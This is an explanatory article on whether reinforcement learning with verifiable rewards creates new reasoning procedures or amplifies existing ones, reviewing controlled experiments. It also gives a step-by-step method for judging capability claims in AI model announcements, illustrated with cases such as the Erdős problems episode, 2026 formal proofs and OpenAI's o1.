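Early in training, the model's successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions, which it was learning to apply more reliably. Macros started to become more common at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500, with parallel contractions coming later.

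The model found new macros fastest at around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macros it wrote had appeared at earlier checkpoints. The macros probably began as rare accidents on easier problems, since 60% of the training problems were at level 1, where a shortcut could appear in a solution that would have succeeded anyway.

A macro is also a fairly small departure from the pretraining data. The chains in that data sometimes showed "qiq" becoming "qs" and then "qs" becoming "a", so a model can form the macro by leaving out "qs". Strikingly, the model learned to leave out the right strings in many different combinations, even though it was not rewarded for doing so validly.

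### Why imitating successes worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict only its own successful answers, token by token. Both methods used the same problems and reward, with four attempts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and ended well ahead on the hardest levels.

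The model trained on its own successes also wrote many non-primitive contractions, so GRPO's advantage did not come from trying more shortcuts. But the share of that model's contractions that were spurious stayed high.

The difference probably comes from how the two methods treat failures. Suppose $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, and that a certain pattern, such as one particular shortcut, appears in $k^+$ of the correct answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Leaving out details such as the limit on each update, GRPO pushes the pattern's probability up or down in proportion to

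$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

With four answers, two of them correct, an invalid rewrite might appear in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The expression is then $2\times(\tfrac12-1)=-1$, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two correct answers, one of which contains the rewrite, so it trains the model to copy it. For a valid macro that appears in both correct answers and neither wrong one, the expression is +2, so GRPO makes the macro more likely.

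This argument predicts the direction of each update but doesn't model the whole training run. Abdulsalam and colleagues also prove that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, the two methods would move the model in the same direction. GRPO's advantage therefore depends on training from small batches, as all real training does.

### What pretraining had to supply

The team then changed the pretraining data and repeated the reinforcement learning. A weight, $\rho$, controlled how strongly the generator favoured contractions. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the contraction has a 25% chance at $\rho=1$ and a 57% chance at $\rho=4$, the value used in the main experiment. A higher weight produces more contractions and longer runs of consecutive contractions.

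Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. With higher weights, both appeared earlier and became more common. The weight affects both the number of contractions in the data and how many come in unbroken runs. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a control dataset with about as many contractions as at $\rho=2$ but fewer in unbroken runs. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the one pretrained at $\rho=1$.

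Even when the model knew every rule, reinforcement learning built shortcuts only if the pretraining data had shown rules applied in sequence to shorten a string. This result is causal because the experimenters changed one feature of the pretraining data and saw the outcome change, which nobody can do with a released model.

### The same test on Qwen3-4B

The test with invented letters doesn't show whether the model learned an operation or memorised a list of useful rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar test with Boolean circuits on Qwen3-4B, a model about a hundred times larger. The operation XOR, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If $g_1=B\oplus B$ and $g_2=A\oplus g_1$, then $g_1$ is always false and $g_2$ simplifies to $A$. The ordinary solution removes one gate per line, while a macro rewrites $A\oplus(B\oplus B)$ directly as $A$.

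They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens, then taught the model by imitation what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. After this stage, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted a 128-token limit but few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solutions were one line too long, 20 of 40 at two lines, 6 of 40 at three and 4 of 40 at four. All these solutions used at least one macro, and every step was valid.

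Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't reuse a memorised string. For each shortcut, the table shows the number of test circuits where it applies and the number where the model used it correctly.

| Shortcut | Needed during RLVR | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X\wedge(Y\oplus\neg Y)\to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X\vee(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
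| $(X\wedge Y)\vee X\to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

The third shortcut resembles the two the model needed in training, since all three remove a part that is always true or always false. The model never used the fourth, which works differently. So the model had learned something more general than a fixed rewrite, but much narrower than Boolean algebra.

Qwen3-4B's training data before the experiment must have included a lot about Boolean algebra, and the model could have inferred which meaningless token stood for XOR. The test therefore can't fully rule out that GRPO brought out knowledge the model already had. The model never used the fourth shortcut, which is some evidence against this, because that shortcut is a standard textbook law and a model recalling textbook simplifications would probably have used it at least once.

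### Composing functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already studied composition in a released model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026). They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh".

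First they showed the model each function's definition, collected its correct answers, and trained it on those answers with the definitions removed. This taught the model what each name meant. They then trained it on problems made from some of the functions and tested it on problems made from the others. These are the approximate results for three kinds of second-stage training:

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
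|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own successes on two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RLVR on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

So the improvement needed both reinforcement learning and problems that required composition. On harder problems, it also grew with the number of attempts. With five nested functions, the model trained on a mixture of one- and two-function problems outscored the model it started from by 4 percentage points on the first attempt and by about 25 after 1,024 attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR versions, the RLVR models' lead had shrunk as the number of attempts increased.

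The kinds of mistakes also changed. On three-function problems, models without successful composition training mostly ignored all but one function or misread the nesting. After RLVR on two-function problems, the model no longer ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were in carrying out a single function.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, the number game described earlier. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic skills for both tasks, then trained it with RLVR on the string problems alone. Its score on Countdown problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model that had the string training but not the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

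Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already be able to compose functions, so reinforcement learning could be amplifying an existing ability. This is plausible because Llama's training data includes a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage may also have hidden the ability, since it trained the model on about 116,000 answers to single-function problems and could have biased it towards using only one function. Reinforcement learning would then have partly reversed that bias. The general idea of composition probably wasn't new to the model, although the combinations of these particular functions certainly were.

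### How hard the problems should be

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all three stages of training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, such as problems about the numbers of animals in several zoos. A program checked the whole solution, so a right answer with a wrong step counted as a failure.

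Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of that length, RLVR raised the score on the first attempt but not the score after 128 attempts, because the latter was already close to 100%. On longer problems, RLVR extended what the model could solve, by up to 42 percentage points at 128 attempts. This gain required training on problems only slightly beyond the pretraining range, with 11 to 14 operations. Training on those also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved.

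This helps reconcile the findings of Yue and colleagues with those of ProRL. Competition mathematics and programming are well represented in pretraining data, so RLVR may add little when the model gets many attempts, whereas unfamiliar puzzles leave more room for improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B was far from solving every AIME problem, and RLVR still didn't expand the set it could solve even with many attempts.

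Zhang and colleagues also measured how much prior exposure the model needed. They pretrained models on problems of every difficulty in one setting, such as zoos, but only on the simplest, two-operation problems in a second. They then used RLVR to train the models on both settings. The model learned to solve harder problems in the second setting, even those with 20 operations, when that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it had made up 0.1% or none. One percent of the 10 billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million, so the result doesn't show that a handful of examples would be enough.

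In their last comparison, they divided a fixed amount of computation between RLVR and mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, adding mid-training beat RLVR alone by 10.8 percentage points. Mostly mid-training with a little RLVR gave the best first-attempt scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while mostly RLVR worked best on problems with 15 to 20. Mid-training included worked solutions to harder problems than the model had seen, so part of the gain came from teaching the model new material rather than from better preparing it to learn from rewards.

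### Experiments where nothing new formed

Other controlled studies have found no new procedures. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 after 10 and have scrambled names. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. By imitation, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to work forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or either way at random. RLVR then used longer problems, with these results:

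| Methods taught | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model already taught both methods quickly learned which one to use for each problem and became better at carrying them out. The other two never found the method they had not been taught. On problems that suited the missing method, their accuracy stayed at 11% to 12%, barely above the 9% expected from guessing.

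Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained several problems, so that each answer fed into the next problem. When the imitation examples included chains of two, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chained examples, RLVR produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

Guessing may partly explain this. With only 11 possible answers, a group of eight random guesses contains a correct one 53% of the time, so GRPO would often have rewarded lucky guesses. A random guess at a transformed string is almost never right, so nearly every reward in the string experiments followed a real composition.

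*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, a workshop poster by Ma and Anand (2026), describes another failure. Models had to write short programs that transform grids of coloured squares. A model that had learned only single operations by imitation still scored 0% on two-operation programs after GRPO. Training on examples of two-operation programs helped only if no single operation could produce the same result. For example, mirroring a grid both horizontally and vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can solve that example with one operation. When a model had already learned to combine operations by imitation, GRPO improved its score by about 2 points at 64 attempts but not at 256 or more, and did not enable it to write longer programs.

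### Why the parts alone are not enough

Several of these failures occur because GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem when every attempt fails, however well the model knows the parts. Qu (2026) tested this directly in *Primitives and Paths*, using three small language models on generated tasks. Some models could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because none of their attempts put all the steps together. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to produce occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

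Qu therefore proposes measuring, before training, how often the model finds a whole solution and how well it performs each step in isolation. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mostly make successes more frequent. If the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, it may learn a new combination of them, provided it occasionally succeeds. If it lacks some of the steps, someone has to teach it those first. A low score on the steps can also mean that the experimenter divided the problem into different steps from the ones the model uses.

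The training problems also have to require the model to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RLVR on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but that the models usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single insertions and deletions barely helped with long sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved performance on both single operations and sequences.

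Yet in Wang and colleagues' study of long tasks, described earlier, training on single operations was enough, probably because their models could already chain steps and only needed to make fewer mistakes. The models that Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions usually ignored the nesting, so practice on single functions could not fix their main problem.

### How far this carries over to large models

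The training method is the same for models of every size, and it always requires an occasional success. The models differ most in what they learned beforehand. Abdulsalam and colleagues could exclude every shortcut from their model's pretraining data, but large models are trained on many textbooks full of compound methods. Some procedures that a small model appears to construct may therefore be ones that a large model learned in pretraining and only has to select. Real problems also seldom have such clearly separate parts, or a limit that makes the ordinary solution impossible.

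Chess gives a more realistic test with known data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RLVR on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RLVR mainly raised the probability of correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This mix may explain why scores after 16 attempts stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

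The order of training stages may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to language models partway through pretraining. Reinforcement learning alone improved GSM8K scores both on the first attempt and after 32 attempts. When the models were first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only sharpened what they already did. Many of the models in the pass@k dispute had also been through imitation training first, but the base models that Yue and colleagues used for mathematics had not.

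For larger models, the evidence is encouraging but less controlled. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on them. On chains of three problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary RLVR, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. The models without this training already solved a large share of the chains, so much of the gain may be greater reliability.

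The controlled experiments support the view that reinforcement learning can build procedures from parts learned in pretraining. The rewriting experiment is the strongest evidence, because its pretraining data contained the steps but none of the shortcuts. For a procedure to form, the model has to sometimes combine the parts successfully, on problems that reward the combination. None of these studies shows reinforcement learning supplying a missing part. This may limit large models less than small ones, because large models see most of the elementary steps in mathematics and programming during pretraining, and those steps can be combined in an enormous number of ways.

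## Judging the claims in a model announcement

A company that announces a model usually publishes a few test scores and a sentence about what the model can now do. Readers rarely get the base model or the training data, so they can't repeat most of the experiments described so far. They can still follow six steps, in order, to work out how much of the claim the published facts support.

1. Restate the claim so that it could turn out false. "The model can do research mathematics" should become a statement about named problems, a success rate and a number of attempts. Decide whether the ability is supposed to be new to the model, to its makers, to the public or to human knowledge.
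2. Identify the comparison. Most announcements compare a model with the company's last product or with a competitor's. Only a comparison with the model's own base model can isolate what post-training added.
3. Check that both models had suitable prompts, the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same computing budget.
4. Check for leaks. The problems or their answers may have been in the training data, or the model may have found them on the web during the test.
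5. Ask what produced the gain: pretraining, mid-training, imitation, reinforcement learning, longer thinking or the software around the model.
6. List what outsiders can't check, and what result would settle each point.

A score can look different once its cost is known. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* gives results for two versions of GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. With two attempts per task, the Pro version solved 54.2% at $15.72 per task, and the Thinking version solved 52.9% at $1.90. Pro therefore scored 1.3 percentage points higher at about eight times the cost per task, a difference in cost that would not appear in a chart of percentages.

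### Starting scores that are too low

Measuring the starting model's score too low inflates the reported gain. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported a starting score well below what the model's developers or independent testers had measured. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly.

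A base model's low score may have ordinary causes, such as the wrong answer format, a poor program for extracting answers, an unsuitable temperature or a short length limit. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to cope with all of these, so a paper may report better reasoning when better test settings would have achieved much the same.

Two published MATH-500 scores for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, differ by 14.7 points. Karan and Du measured 49.6% with plain sampling. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tuned the settings for each model and reported 64.3%. If a paper started from the lower score and reported a gain of 21.4 points, the gain *Spurious Rewards* reported for random rewards, the trained model would score 71.0%, only 6.7 points above the score with tuned settings. Comparisons between different rewards would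 still hold, because every run began from the same model, but most of the gain over the starting model would disappear.

One objection is that some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the trained models got none. Chandak and colleagues accept that this isn't entirely fair, but reply that a trained model should at least beat worked examples, which require no training. Standardised tests can also understate a base model's ability. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%, a gap probably due more to format than to mathematical ability.

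Scores can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists this as a source of apparent gains, alongside unequal budgets and contamination. Suppose a model is given 100 questions with four options each, gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. If training makes it guess on those 40, it will get about ten right. Its score will rise from 50% to about 60% without any gain in knowledge, and its wrong answers will rise from 10 to about 40. If an announcement gives only the share of correct answers, this change will look like progress.

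Even a clean split between training and test problems may not make a benchmark score much more informative. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same score as training on its test problems. This suggests that a high score mostly means the model has mastered that kind of problem.

### Thirty problems and one run

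Scores on small tests are noisy, and an AIME competition has only 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

The researchers then retested published models with the same software and with settings tuned for each method. Each figure is an average score followed by its standard deviation, across ten runs for AIME and three for MATH-500.

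| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1, after reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR, after reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, after reinforcement learning | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
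| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

If two models have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.6 points with ten runs of each model, so the gain is more than three times the standard error. With a single run of each, the standard error would be 8.2 points, and the same gain would be indistinguishable from chance. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but almost none of that improvement remained when the models were retested.

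Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the 2024 competition and 0.1 on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to old benchmarks. Contamination could produce the same pattern, because the 2024 problems were public before the base model came out. The 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 is much larger than the noise, but it is weak evidence about reasoning given Qwen's record of memorising that test.

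They also conclude that instruction tuning remains better than reinforcement learning, because Qwen's own instruction-tuned model beats Oat-Zero on several tests. But Qwen also used reinforcement learning to train that model, so readers can't tell from a label such as "Instruct" which training stage produced a score.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Developers often announce that an ability has appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

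Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently, the expected score is $p^{10}$. The expected number of wrong tokens is $10(1-p)$, which falls linearly as $p$ rises.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10.7% |
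| 90% | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

If each row were a larger model, the last column would suggest that the ability was missing at first and then appeared, while the middle column would show steady progress from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, where the jump became a gradual improvement when they measured how far each answer was from the right one. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the right option is the model's top choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

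*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that gradual metrics smooth out some jumps in scores but that others remain. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can end in two separate groups, one with high scores and one with low.

A strict metric is useful to people who use a model because they often need the whole answer to be right, as in a proof, where one false step makes the proof invalid. But a sudden rise on a strict metric is poor evidence that training created a new mechanism at that moment. Anyone who claims it did should publish a gradual measure and the scores of the models in between. Even a strict metric can overstate how useful a model's work is. METR's *Notes* summarise its March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

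### Which stage produced the gain

A released system combines a base model, several kinds of post-training, a thinking budget, and software that may search the web, run code or pick the best of many answers. Companies usually improve several of these at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models arrived. But within a few months, developers had also begun to spend more computing power on each answer and to train more heavily with reinforcement learning, so the timing can't separate these causes. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

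OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reported how well the company's base models predict text they were not trained on. The measure is log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of the perplexity that Yue and colleagues used. Pretraining lowers it directly, so it describes a model before any reinforcement learning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At a log-perplexity of $\ell$, the typical probability of the right token is $e^{-\ell}$, so these figures correspond to about 37%, 40% and 47%. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about three million times as probable.

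METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The flat period is more informative for the dispute about reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar values. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability measure and o3 scored 149. He attributes much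 of that difference to reinforcement learning.

From early 2026, base models also improved quickly, so readers can't attribute the whole gain over an earlier model in an announcement from that year to reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks the various training methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict. This is compatible with Lorica's example, because reinforcement learning can account for the whole difference between two models with equally good base models and still depend on what those base models learned.

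Often there is no single correct way to divide a gain between a better base model and reinforcement learning. In a hypothetical example, an old base model scores 10% on a test, and 30% after reinforcement learning. A new base model scores 20%, and 80% after the same reinforcement learning. A company that introduces both changes together sees a rise of 70 points. The new base model alone adds 10 points and reinforcement learning alone adds 20. The other 40 appear only when the two are combined, so any rule for dividing them is a convention. In the experiments with Llama and Qwen, the same reinforcement learning also gave very different gains on different base models.

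The published data have other limits. They come from a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code, so part of the improvement could reflect more code in the training mix. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Recent base models have probably also learned from text that earlier reasoning models wrote, in which case some gains from earlier reinforcement learning would now appear as better pretraining. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure the benefit of thinking for longer, because writing a chain of thought doesn't lower it.

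The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the speed-up happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the research from those years then produced results all at once. If so, the steep trend is a poor basis for predicting 2027, but this would not change which training stage produced the gains of 2026.

Broader capability measures didn't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A base model that predicts better may therefore not gain as much from long reasoning as its loss would suggest. Kaplan (2026) published a similar loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He says loss is a good way to forecast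 a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Outsiders would also need each model's test scores before and after every training stage to tell which stage produced a gain.

### Finding a solution or inventing one

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on his website. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

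The claim fails at the first step of the procedure. The problems were "unsolved" only in the sense that one website's owner didn't know of a solution. A literature search, which is the test for a result that is supposed to be new to human knowledge, would have found the papers, because GPT-5 found them in the literature. GPT-5's search was still useful, since a published solution can be hard to find if its author used different terms or was working on another problem. But it is evidence of skill at searching for and recognising mathematics, and little evidence of skill at producing it.

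The same confusion can arise in a test of invention. Suppose a tester asks four models to invent a training method as good as one that people recently developed. Two were trained on data that didn't include the human method, and they achieve only a small part of its gain. The other two are newer, were trained on data that described the method, and do better.

The newer models may have become better at inventing methods, but they also had the answer, or at least a description of it, in their training data, and the four scores can't show how much each advantage contributed. Testing the newer models on a method developed after their training data ended would answer that. A test with a leak like this would still be somewhat informative, because a model trained on a description of a method still has to make it work. But it would measure the model's ability to carry out an idea rather than to invent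 one.

### What a new proof can show

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a general-purpose model had solved the unit distance problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. These claims pass the check that the Erdős claim failed, because nobody had already published the solutions. "General-purpose" means that the model wasn't built only for geometry, but its post-training could still have included a lot of mathematics.

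On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

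Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the AI-assisted proof as a proof of the classical conjecture.

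The proof is correct and new to mathematics, so whatever produced it can't have copied it from published work. The system that produced it consisted of a mathematician, a model, a proof checker and a great deal of computation. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The descriptions "an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" and "a mathematician used an AI as a tool" each leave out one of these contributions.

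The proof is even less informative about the stage of training that made it possible. At least three accounts fit it equally well:

- Pretraining gave Claude a wide enough knowledge of mathematics to connect distant ideas, and reinforcement learning only made it patient and reliable.
- Reinforcement learning taught Claude procedures for building long proofs that its base model didn't have.
- The base model could have made the same suggestion once in many thousands of attempts, and the checker would have made up for its mistakes elsewhere.

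The checker rejects invalid steps immediately, so an unreliable model can still finish a long argument if it can make enough attempts. A formal proof of 17 million lines is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than an unaided proof of the same length would be. A program can't as easily check the choice of which ideas to combine, and training may have made the most difference there.

To decide between these accounts, someone would have to repeat the search with Claude's base model, then with the model after each later training stage, using the same software and budget. Only Anthropic could do this. Even then, Alpöge couldn't give the same guidance, because he now knows how the proof goes.

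In OpenAI's figures, the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 began as log-perplexity fell, which suggests that better prediction contributed to them. But the models that made the breakthroughs had also been through new rounds of post-training.

### OpenAI's o1, assessed in full

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 in the post *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which described it as a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before it answers. The post's main evidence was that o1 did much better than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading chat model, in mathematics, programming and science.

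| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Restate the claim | o1 solves far more competition problems per attempt than GPT-4o. OpenAI presented this as new to the public. A stronger claim, that training had created an ability to reason, would need separate evidence. |
| Identify the comparison | GPT-4o, a finished chat model. OpenAI did not name o1's base model or publish its scores. |
| Check the conditions | On AIME 2024, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 74.4% with one attempt. With the most common of 64 answers, they scored 13.4% and 83.3%. The number of attempts was equal, but o1 wrote much more per attempt. |
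| Check for leaks | OpenAI gave October 2023 as the end of o1's training knowledge, and the competition took place in early 2024. Outsiders could not check the post-training data. |
| Ask which stage produced the gain | OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time to think. They did not include the base model with many attempts. |
| List what outsiders could not check | The base model, the training problems, any imitation stage before reinforcement learning, and the full chains of thought, which OpenAI hid from users. |

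Two of the announcement's most impressive figures need careful reading because the model had many attempts at each problem. o1 scored 93% on AIME 2024 by generating 1,000 answers per problem and letting a trained scoring program choose among them, and there is no matching figure for GPT-4o. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, it scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions, it scored about 362, above the gold medal threshold. The higher score measures what the model can reach when a grader is available to pick out the successes, so it should not be compared with a person's medal.

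The single-attempt gain on AIME is 65 points, or about 20 of the 30 problems, which is much too large to be noise or a formatting fault. The gap is even larger when each model's answer is chosen by vote from the same number of attempts, so o1's advantage doesn't come from choosing among more answers. It may come partly from longer answers, but no one had shown that GPT-4o could do as well just by writing more, so learning to use the extra length is part of what o1's training achieved.

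In 2024, readers could not rule out that o1 outperformed GPT-4o because it had a better base model. The figures published in November 2026 show that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a better base model is unlikely to be the main cause. Most of the gain probably came from the training and thinking that followed pretraining. No one outside OpenAI yet knows how much of it came from imitation, reinforcement learning or any mid-training.

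It is reasonable to conclude that o1's post-training enabled it to solve, in one attempt, many hard problems that GPT-4o almost always failed. It is unclear whether o1's own base model could already solve them occasionally. OpenAI could largely answer that question by testing the base model on the same 30 problems, with a well-chosen prompt and a few thousand attempts at each, and checking that correct answers rest on valid reasoning.
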